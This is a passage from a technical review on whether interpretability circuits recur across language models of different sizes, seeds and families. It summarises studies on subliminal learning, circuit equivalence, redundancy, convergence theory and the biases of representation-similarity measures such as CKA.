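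Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced subliminal learning to a direction in the activations that is partly specific to each model. Adding OLMo-3-7B's own direction for a trait made the model worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen model with the same trait, but improved predictions between two fine-tuned versions of OLMo-3-7B. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile in models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. It appeared when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights.

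The most systematic comparison weakens the case for shared starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common and found transfer in every condition, including in some runs that trained all the weights of Pythia-160M. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The figures in brackets are the median rise in that animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

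| What teacher and student shared | Pythia-160M | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% (35.3) | 86% (9.6) |
| Starting weights, but not data | 47% (6.0) | 37% (2.1) |
| Data, but not starting weights | 16% (1.9) | 48% (3.4) |
| Neither | 19% (0.8) | 37% (2.5) |

"Data" means the order of the training text for Pythia, whose models all saw the same text, and the text itself for OLMo. Being the same model made a large difference in both families, but shared starting weights had a clear benefit only in Pythia. Between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, 18% of students passed the same threshold.

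Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in that setting. Transfer there doesn't depend entirely on shared internals, because any student with the same vocabulary can be trained directly on the teacher's probabilities for animal names. When Tang and colleagues restricted training to the teacher's top-ranked tokens and excluded animal names, some transfer remained within Pythia-160M, but almost none from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

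Subliminal learning is at best indirect evidence about circuits. It shows that a model and its copies share internal directions that unrelated models mostly lack, but it doesn't show that two training runs from the same starting weights produce the same circuit with the same attention heads.

### Patterson's tests on circuits

Patterson's similarity test could compare attention heads by their relative depth in the network, what they attend to and copy, and when they form during training. A head's number within its layer doesn't affect its function, so two separately trained models would match on it only by chance, which makes a match good evidence of descent.

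The conjunction test can distinguish heads that look alike. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both respond to a repeated name, so someone who found only the first kind in one model and only the second in another might take them for versions of the same part. GPT-2 small has both, so they are different parts.

Like vertebrae, the three name movers in GPT-2 small, or several induction heads in one model, also fail this test. They resemble serial homologues because they repeat a common design, but each began with its own random weights and none is a copy of another. In a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Chris Olah describes a related pattern in image classifiers, where some large models have several specialised versions of a detector that smaller ones have only in a general form. Olah considered comparing this to gene duplication but thought the analogy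 weak, because nothing had been duplicated. So if a small model has one induction head and a large model has six, only the role can correspond, and no fact determines which of the six is "the same" head.

An invented family tree can illustrate congruence. Models P1 and P2 are fine-tuned from a base model P, while Q1 and Q2 are fine-tuned from a separately trained base model Q. P1 and Q1 were fine-tuned on arithmetic, and P2 and Q2 on conversations.

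| Invented trait | P1 | P2 | Q1 | Q2 | Trait follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an induction head | yes | yes | yes | yes | No grouping |
| Location of strongest name mover | 9.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Lineage |
| Signal that steers the name mover | position | position | identity | identity | Lineage |
| Has extra heads for fetching numbers | yes | no | yes | no | Fine-tuning data |

The location of the name mover and the signal that steers it match the tree of descent, so the models probably inherited both from P and Q. The extra heads for numbers do not match the tree. They are homoplastic, meaning they are shared but not inherited from a common ancestor, and probably arose twice in response to similar data. All four models have an induction head, but P and Q formed theirs separately, so this trait has two origins rather than four.

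Chance can produce congruence too. There are three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so a trait that pairs them at random will match the lineage one time in three. Five independent traits would all match it by chance only once in $3^5 = 243$ cases. But traits of one circuit are often not independent, because a change in one head can alter what the next head has to compute.

Developers usually know how they made a model, so interpretability researchers don't have to infer its ancestry as biologists do, though the records can be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models, which were supposed to have different starting weights, had used the same seed to set them. They had to retrain two models to make their comparison. An earlier study that treated those models as independent would have mistaken similarities caused by shared starting weights for independent agreement.

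A small and a large model trained separately have no common ancestor, so the congruence test rules out homology before anyone examines their circuits. Any resemblance between the circuits must be due to parallelism, convergence or chance.

### Is a shared recipe a kind of inheritance?

One objection is that common descent should be traced through how models are made rather than through their weights. Developers copy code, tokenisers and datasets from one model to the next, and keep the changes that work. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, treats ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, image classifiers with 50 and 101 layers, as homologous because they share a design. On this view, a circuit that recurs across the Pythia family resembles deep homology. The recipe would correspond to the gene *Pax6*, as an old, shared starting point from which each model builds its own version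 of the circuit.

The same article also provides an argument against this view. It acknowledges that networks "do not evolve through phylogenetic inheritance" and offers the biological terms only as useful descriptions. One of its examples is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which can compute AND, OR or XOR depending on its weights. The design limits what the network can compute but doesn't determine which of the three it computes. Likewise, the code for a transformer contains no instructions for an induction head, so training has to produce one each time. Olah's note compares the recurrence of circuits to the same mutation arising several times independently, which is close to what happened to the sticklebacks that lost their spines in separate lakes.

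Both views can be right if they refer to different levels. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings. Similarly, the induction heads of two Pythia models are homologous as attention heads, because both come from the same code, but not as induction heads. The case against inheritance is stronger for the circuits themselves.

Whether a shared training recipe counts as inheritance affects how to count evidence. If it does, a circuit found in five sizes of Pythia might reflect one peculiarity of Pythia's data or design, and models from other developers would be a better check than a sixth size. If each size counts as an independent case, the five agreements are stronger evidence that the task and the design favour the circuit, though a larger model might still have room for a different method. Researchers can test these views by holding size fixed and changing the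 recipe. Circuits that depend on a shared recipe should then differ more, while those that the task strongly favours should persist.

Researchers who want true homologues can prune the large model they care about and study the result. Every head in the small model would then have a known ancestor in the large one. A head's importance could still change, as it did in DistilGPT2, where ablating the number-detecting head does more than twice as much damage as in GPT-2 small.

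## What it takes for two circuits to be the same

Pythia-410M was trained independently of GPT-2 small, so anyone who claims that the indirect-object circuit reappears in it has to specify what has reappeared. It could be anything from the two models' outputs to the values of their weights.

### Five levels of sameness

The table gives five levels at which two circuits can match, with the indirect-object circuit as the example.

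| Level | What the two circuits share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Answers on the task | Both models answer "Mary" |
| Algorithm | Intermediate steps | Both detect the repeated name, then avoid it |
| Component roles | The jobs that the parts do | Both have heads that detect duplicates and heads that copy names |
| Wiring and position | Connections between the parts, and their depth | In both, S-inhibition heads carry the signal from the duplicate detectors to the name movers, late in the network |
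| Directions and weights | The vectors that carry information, or the weights themselves | The direction that marks "John" as repeated in one model also does so in the other |

A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at another. The sea slugs *Melibe* and *Dendronotus* swim in similar ways but use different neural wiring. In GPT-2 small, pruning MLP neurons made the model prefer the wrong name even though every attention head in its indirect-object circuit was intact.

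Even a single level of description can be ambiguous. "Find the name that appears only once" and "detect the repeated name and suppress it" both describe how GPT-2 small picks a name. A model that counted how often each name appeared would match the first description but not the second.

The weak form of universality concerns algorithms, while the strong form concerns representations, which belong in the last row. Roles and wiring fall in between, so finding name movers in a second model supports more than the weak form but less than the strong one. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found mixed evidence in small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, as two rotations of a square combine into a third. The networks consistently used one algorithm, which relies on representing the elements as matrices. However, a family of circuits can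 implement this algorithm, and which of them a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Researchers have since disputed whether networks that learn modular addition, one of the simplest cases, even share an algorithm.

### When and where previous-token heads form

Suppose a researcher finds two heads that track noun phrases in layer 4 of Pythia-14M. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, uses this invented case to ask what should carry over to a retrained copy of the model, given that the heads' numbers will not. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which parts of two models might correspond:

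- **Functional:** they do the same job, so removing them has similar effects.
- **Developmental:** they form at similar points in training.
- **Positional:** they occupy similar layers, counted either by number or as a fraction of the model's depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other parts in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

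Most of these axes fit the levels in the table, but the developmental axis concerns a circuit's history instead of its finished form. Biologists use similar evidence when they compare how two organs develop. Trott considers function the only axis strictly necessary for claiming that two circuits do the same thing, though matches on the others add confidence. Induction heads do well by this standard. Studies have found that they correspond in function, timing, relative position and relations to other heads, but Trott knows of no study that has examined their configuration.

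Trott tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit. He took 16 checkpoints from each of 36 models, nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. He ran each checkpoint on ten English stories of about 1,000 words. A head's score on a sentence was the share of its attention that went to the previous token, averaged over every token after the first.

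The highest-scoring head's score followed almost the same course in every model. It began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between score curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. In larger models, the score began to climb slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher level.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, when the scores were still low, and any two curves that stay low and then jump at about the same time will correlate strongly. All 36 models also learned from the same text with the same training recipe. The timing does fit results from outside Pythia, however. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads, which depend on previous-token heads, formed slightly later, at 2.5 to 5 billion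 tokens.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Across model sizes, Trott found only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. He measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so the experiment does not show whether they do the same job in each model.

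### Matching directions after a rotation

At the most detailed level, separately trained models rarely match as they stand, and there is a simple reason not to expect them to. The residual stream has no fixed coordinate system. Suppose an engineer rotates every vector $h$ in the stream with an orthogonal matrix $R$, which preserves lengths and angles, and changes the weights $W$ with which each component reads the stream to $WR^{\top}$. Each component then receives exactly what it did before:

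$$(WR^{\top})(Rh) = Wh.$$

Leaving normalisation aside, the model's outputs don't change either. Two models could therefore have the same features and still look unrelated when someone compares their activations number by number.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for such a rotation between seeds of a roughly 104,000-parameter transformer that checks nested brackets, and between nine seeds of Pythia-70M. The main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. McCann trained one on the activations of one seed and applied it to another. In the middle and later layers of Pythia-70M, its reconstructions were less accurate than using the average activation for every input. McCann then found the single rotation that best aligned the two models' activations on a batch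 of text. With this rotation applied, the same dictionary captured 85–99% of the variance.

Good reconstruction is an easy test to pass, however. In the bracket models, the dictionary captured about 98% of the variance after rotation, but it also captured 94–98% in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The recovery may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the overall shape of the two sets of activations. A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. Pythia-70M showed a real but partial match on this test, with the average correlation between a feature's activity in two seeds rising from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer.

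Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation account. Dictionaries trained separately on different Pythia seeds contained similar directions before any rotation, with an average best-match cosine similarity above 0.9. McCann concludes that the rotation between seeds is effectively random, but a random rotation of about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions should leave best matches of around 0.2. The high figure may come from how McCann trained the dictionaries.

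The weights still differed after alignment, and so did the importance of individual components. When McCann used one bracket model to predict how much each component would matter in another, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69.

A rotation can't relate models of different widths. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, so comparing them requires a more general linear map. Such a map is more flexible, so a good fit is weaker evidence that two circuits are the same.

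### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use linear maps to test whether two models run the same algorithm, even if nobody has worked out what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. In practice, the test on models A and B works as follows:

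1. Find the components that make up the circuit for the task in each model.
2. Create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. The variants should still run the original algorithm, since the parts that carry it out are intact.
3. Measure how closely a linear map can convert A's activations into those of one of its variants, and into those of B.
4. Record whether A is closer to its own variant than to B. Do the same for B, and repeat with other variants.

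If both models run the same algorithm, B should look like just another variant of A, and A should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the fractions of comparisons in which each model is closer to its own variant. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_A + p_B - 1|.$$

It equals 1 if both fractions are one half, and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants. It also equals 1 if $p_A$ is 1 and $p_B$ is 0, so the fractions are worth checking separately.

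Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One approach is to sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10 in order. Another is to look for duplicates, because a list of ten entries without duplicates must contain all ten numbers. They built six transformers by hand, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. All were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour hardly distinguished them. Models that used the same procedure had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so it also reflected how different two algorithms were.

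Sun and Toneva studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B have equivalent interpretations on this task, so interpreting the smaller one would be enough.

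The hand-built models support the method better than the language models do. Models in one family share a tokeniser and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. Separating these explanations would require comparing models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one. There were also unexplained exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. And because the test starts from a known circuit in each model, researchers still have to find the large model's components, though they don't have to interpret them.

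### One behaviour, several circuits

Comparing two models' circuits assumes that each model has one circuit to compare. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks so small that they could try every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

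Méloux and colleagues found many parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Within a single part, they could assign different logical operations to the same neurons, and each assignment was consistent with every activation. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that might hold each algorithm's intermediate values. For both algorithms, overwriting those neurons changed the output exactly as it would if the network were running that algorithm.

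Two researchers could study the same network and report different circuits because they chose different explanations. They could also choose matching explanations for two networks that have little else in common. XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so few observations can rule out an explanation. A language task has far more inputs, but a language model also has far more parts from which to build an explanation.

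*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar problem in Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, given "A B C D", then ten unrelated words, then "A B C", the right answer is D. The prompts differed only in how common their words were in the training data. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, and a fifth mixed them as a control. The researchers ran an automatic search three times for each condition. The search starts with the whole network and removes connections that barely affect the output.

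In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found for different conditions shared 37% of their combined connections, but circuits from repeated searches within one condition shared only 39%. Connections found for only one condition improved accuracy on the others 81–97% as much as on their own. The models therefore seem to copy rare and common words in the same way. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that depended on different components. In these transformers, connections specific to one rule did not improve accuracy on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms.

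The researchers then kept only the connections that appeared in all five conditions. This common core recovered much less of the full circuit's accuracy in larger models:

| Model | Connections in the model | Share kept in an average circuit | Circuit accuracy recovered by the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 53.3% |
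| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 13.7% |

A looser core, made up of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. This suggests that larger models do not rely less on a shared mechanism, despite the fall.

The researchers attribute the fall to redundancy. If a model can send the same information along several routes, the search may keep one route in one condition and another in the next. If there were two equally good routes and each search kept one at random, five searches would all keep the same route only once in 16 cases. With four routes, they would do so once in 256. The strict core then has gaps even though each circuit works.

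The number of possible connections can't explain the whole fall, because Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number, but their cores recover 53% and 14% respectively. Unstable searches are clearly part of the explanation, since three searches on the same condition agreed on 68–73% of connections in Pythia-70M and 21–27% in Pythia-1.4B. The larger model may also have several complete, independent routes, but this is less certain. To establish it, researchers would have to ablate several circuits together and see whether the behaviour survives until the last one is gone.

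A low overlap between lists of connections is therefore poor evidence that two models of different sizes work differently. This also limits what we can predict from a small model. If redundancy does grow with size, the copying algorithm could carry over from Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B even though predictions about damage do not, since cutting a connection that the small model depends on might have no effect on the large one.

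### Unrelated tasks can share a circuit

High overlap between circuits can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic, indirect objects and exam questions, in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of the attention heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% for importance on at least half of 1,000 examples.

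Li and Subramani found that, with one ranking method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). When they applied two ranking methods to the same task, the overlap was only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. With the first method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With the second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

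Much of the overlap came from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the start of the text. These shared components probably do general work that almost any task needs, so finding them in two circuits is weak evidence that the circuits are the same.

Li and Subramani compared tasks within a model, but comparisons between models need the same precaution. Let $C_t^{S}$ and $C_t^{L}$ be the circuits for task $t$ in a small and a large model, and let $s$ measure how similar two circuits are, for example in their component roles. For a set of $k$ tasks, the relevant quantity is how far the match exceeds the average match with the other tasks:

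$$s(C_t^{S}, C_t^{L}) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{u \neq t} s(C_t^{S}, C_u^{L}).$$

Suppose the indirect-object circuits of a small model and a large model have a similarity of 0.60. If the small model's circuit also has a similarity of 0.56 with the large model's addition circuit, almost none of the 0.60 is specific to indirect objects. Trott's correlations need a similar comparison, such as the correlation between previous-token heads and another type of head that forms at around the same time.

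### Coarse descriptions recur more and predict less

Li and Subramani also built circuits from individual MLP neurons and got nearly the opposite results. The table compares the two kinds of circuit under the first ranking method.

| | Heads and MLPs | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

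The coarse circuits were nearly the same across examples but barely distinguished the tasks. The neuron circuits distinguished most tasks well, although few of their neurons recurred across examples. The indirect-object task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from sparse autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits, so switching to features did not remove the trade-off. These figures measure recurrence across examples within a model, and recurrence across models is a harder test.

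Sun and Toneva describe the trade-off in general terms. They define the compression of an interpretation $A$ as the greatest distance $d$ between any two of its implementations, meaning the circuits that fit it:

$$\kappa(A) = \sup_{F,\,F'} d(F, F').$$

At one extreme, the interpretation is a complete copy of one circuit. Only that circuit fits it, so $\kappa$ is zero and the interpretation predicts the effect of every possible intervention. At the other extreme, the interpretation specifies only the output for each input. Every circuit that produces those outputs fits, however it works, so the interpretation doesn't predict the effect of ablating a head.

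Useful claims about recurrence lie between these extremes. "The model detects the repeated name and avoids it" could be true of models with 100 million and 3 billion parameters. If so, both will make mistakes when something hides the repetition. To know which heads to ablate to cause those mistakes, a researcher also needs the component roles, their wiring and the number of backups. In Pythia, the routes that a search recovers become less consistent as the models grow.

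## Whether independently trained models should converge as they grow

If Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B have the same circuit, neither inherited it, so either similar pressures during training produced it twice or the match is luck. Several researchers argue that such pressures make models more alike as they grow. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models share an objective, predicting the next token, and much of their training text.
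2. The more a task demands, the fewer solutions it has.
3. Larger models can reach solutions that smaller ones can't, and training favours the simple ones.
4. Capable models therefore come to represent their inputs in similar ways.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of the convergence hypothesis. It proposed that networks are converging on one statistical model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. The paper likens photographs and sentences to shadows of the same world.

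### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) uses the name "contravariance principle" for the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. It counts task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B, so the solutions to A are a subset of the solutions to B. Many kinds of network could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object.

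Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the principle is a tautology. It also doesn't guarantee that the remaining solutions are alike, because a task could leave only two methods that have nothing in common. For example, sorting a list and searching it for duplicates both solve the number-list task that Sun and Toneva used.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version in which similarity does follow. They consider a layer in which each neuron applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose that a linear map converts network A's activations exactly into network B's, both at this layer and at the next. Let $d$ be the number of neurons in A's layer, and let $m$ be the smallest number that a network of this design must use to do the task well. Then

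$$\text{share of A's neurons that match a single neuron in B} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d},$$

where matching neurons may differ in scale. If the task requires 700 of 1,000 neurons, at least 70% have a match. The proof relies on the bend that ReLU puts in a neuron's output at zero. A linear map can't remove the bend, so B must have one in the same place.

Another theorem covers what Yamins and Nayebi call minimal networks, which have no redundant neurons. If two minimal networks match at the last layer, they also match at every earlier layer, with rare exceptions. In transformers, these results apply to MLP neurons and attention heads but not to the individual coordinates of the residual stream.

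Yamins and Nayebi don't settle whether trained networks are minimal. They suspect that language models need a moderate or high share of their neurons, since larger models keep predicting better. But GPT-2 small has backup name movers, and redundancy seems to grow with size in Pythia, so at least some circuits are far from minimal. Yamins and Nayebi also cite experiments by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On harder tasks, networks trained from different seeds became more alike in their dynamics but less alike in their weights. This supports the weak form of universality, which concerns algorithms, more than the strong form.

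The principle is also harder to apply to a single circuit than to a whole model. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) presents a theorem which suggests that the diversity of tasks is the main cause of convergence. Predicting text is a very broad task, but completing sentences about John and Mary is a tiny part of it, so a model could complete them in any of several ways with almost no effect on its overall loss (its average prediction error). Cao and Yamins warn neuroscientists that simplified tasks may have "many solutions that are not much like each other", and interpretability researchers often choose such tasks.

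### What extra capacity does

Huh and colleagues argue that larger networks should converge more because, if there is a best way to represent the data, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Two large networks could both find it, while two small ones that can't express it might learn different approximations.

However, a larger network can express many more of the alternatives. Cao and Yamins suggest that when a task is fairly simple, networks are most constrained if they are only just large enough to do it. Extra capacity can therefore help or hinder convergence, and the argument needs some reason for large networks to arrive at the same solution. Huh and colleagues propose that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in bigger networks. Developers encourage this by penalising large weights, but Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend towards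 simple functions even without a penalty.

A simple function can still have several implementations. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits for XOR, a very simple function, within one small network. A bias toward simple functions would therefore make large models agree on their outputs, but they would only agree on circuits if there were also a bias toward simple mechanisms.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised case. They consider a learner that gives each observation $x$ a vector $f(x)$ and tries to tell pairs that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the learner reaches

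$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The fraction is how much more often $x_a$ occurs near $x_b$ than it does in general. If "thunder" appears in 1% of all passages but in 20% of those that mention lightning, the logarithm is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. This number depends only on the data, so every learner that reaches the optimum has the same similarities between its vectors. If each image also corresponds to exactly one caption, and each caption to one image, learners trained on images and on text reach the same similarities.

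The proof is about the vectors that the networks learn to produce. Two networks could compute the same vectors by different steps, so even in this ideal case, convergence of representations doesn't establish convergence of circuits.

### Why this may not help small models

Huh and colleagues sum up their findings in a line adapted from Tolstoy: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". They think a model with a million parameters could detect dogs quite differently from one with a billion. This should worry anyone who studies small models to understand large ones.

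To see the problem, let $S(\varepsilon)$ be the set of solutions with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a large model has a loss of 2 and a small one has a loss of 3. Then

$$S(2) \subset S(3),$$

and the small model's solution is in $S(3)$ but outside $S(2)$. If ten large models turned out to be nearly identical, that would be evidence that the solutions in $S(2)$ are alike. It would not show that the small model's solution is close to them. If the large models agree because only they have the capacity for the shared solution, the small model must be doing something else.

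Two lines of research could help to close this gap. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a language model's abilities consist of many separate skills, which they called quanta, and that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. Suppose that the $k$th most common skill is needed for a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that a model has learned the first $n$ skills. The loss from the skills it lacks is then proportional to

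$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

This is a power law, so if the number of skills grows in proportion to a model's size, the hypothesis explains why loss falls so smoothly as models grow. It also implies that a large model has all of a small model's skills plus rarer ones. In artificial data made of many unrelated puzzles, networks learned the common puzzles first. In Pythia models, the loss on some individual tokens fell sharply at a particular size, as expected if the model had gained a single skill, but the loss on others fell gradually.

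But two models can have the same skill without using the same circuit. A small model might choose between "is" and "are" by looking at the nearest noun, while a large one finds the subject of the sentence. Both would have some skill at grammatical agreement, but the large model would have replaced the small one's shortcut instead of adding to it. The hypothesis gives the strongest reason to expect shared circuits for common skills that a small model already performs about as well as a large one, and copying repeated text is a good candidate. It gives no reason to expect them for rare skills that appear only in large models.

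The other line of research concerns width, the number of neurons or vector coordinates in a layer. With ordinary settings, a wide network's internal features can change by much more or less during training than a narrow one's. Theorists have worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that features change at a similar rate at every width. Nikhil Vyas and colleagues used this scaling in 2023 and found that sufficiently wide networks had the same loss early in training, gave matching predictions on individual test examples, and had consistent internal representations.

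On a simple image task, narrow and wide networks agreed throughout training. On harder image classification and on language modelling, the agreement weakened as training went on. Part of the difference was random variation between runs, which averaging several narrow networks removed. But these averages still performed worse than a single wide network, so the narrow networks also differed from it systematically.

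In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) regard such results, and the practice of tuning training settings on small models for use on large ones, as signs of an emerging theory of training. They expect the theory to describe mainly coarse averages and to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". A circuit with two or three important heads could easily be such a case. Model families also usually vary in depth as well as width, and the experiments on width alone can't show the effect of depth.

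### How to measure similarity

Most evidence on convergence comes from whole layers rather than circuits. Researchers give two models the same $n$ inputs and record one activation vector per input from a layer of each. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the resulting tables, with a row for each input and every column shifted to average zero. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

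where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. CKA is 1 if the two models place the inputs in the same arrangement and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's activations doesn't change it, and the two vectors can have different lengths.

Because of the squares, CKA depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most. Imagine that two models share one direction with a variance of 20, and that each also has 50 directions of its own with a variance of 1. With many inputs, their CKA is

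$$\frac{20^2}{20^2+50\times 1^2}\approx 0.89,$$

although 71% of each model's variance has no counterpart in the other. A circuit that used only the smaller directions would have no counterpart either.

Another measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, finds the $k$ inputs closest to a given input in each model and computes the fraction that appear on both lists. If $k$ is 10 and three inputs are on both lists, the overlap is 0.3. This measure ignores exact distances, so the overlap can be high even if one model spreads its inputs much more unevenly than the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two sets of distances, often by rank.

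### Bigger networks can look more alike by chance

In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared language models with image models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring how often captions that a language model placed close together belonged to pictures that an image model placed close together. Better language models overlapped more with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

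The comparison between images and text matters here mainly because of what it revealed about the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider networks score higher on CKA even when their representations are unrelated. A formula from Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, gives the average CKA after someone shuffles one model's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's:

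$$\frac{\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}}{n-1}.$$

Here $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are roughly the numbers of directions along which each model's activations vary substantially. For two tables of random noise with $d$ columns each, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.33 if $d$ is 512 and about 0.80 if $d$ is 4,096. Real activations vary along fewer directions than noise does, so the CKA expected by chance is usually lower. Chance inflates neighbour overlap much less, because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 in this case, regardless of width.

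Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs many times, finding the best-matching layers each time, and using a high percentile of these chance scores as the new zero. Across 204 pairs of language and image models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

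Shi and colleagues dispute half of this conclusion. The correction subtracts a threshold set largely by the layers with the most active directions, which may not be the layers that gave the best match. If that threshold rises with model size faster than the raw score does, the correction can remove or reverse a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end, the trend with language-model size kept its direction after correction. So width does inflate measured similarity, but whether models also converge in their overall arrangement is still unresolved.

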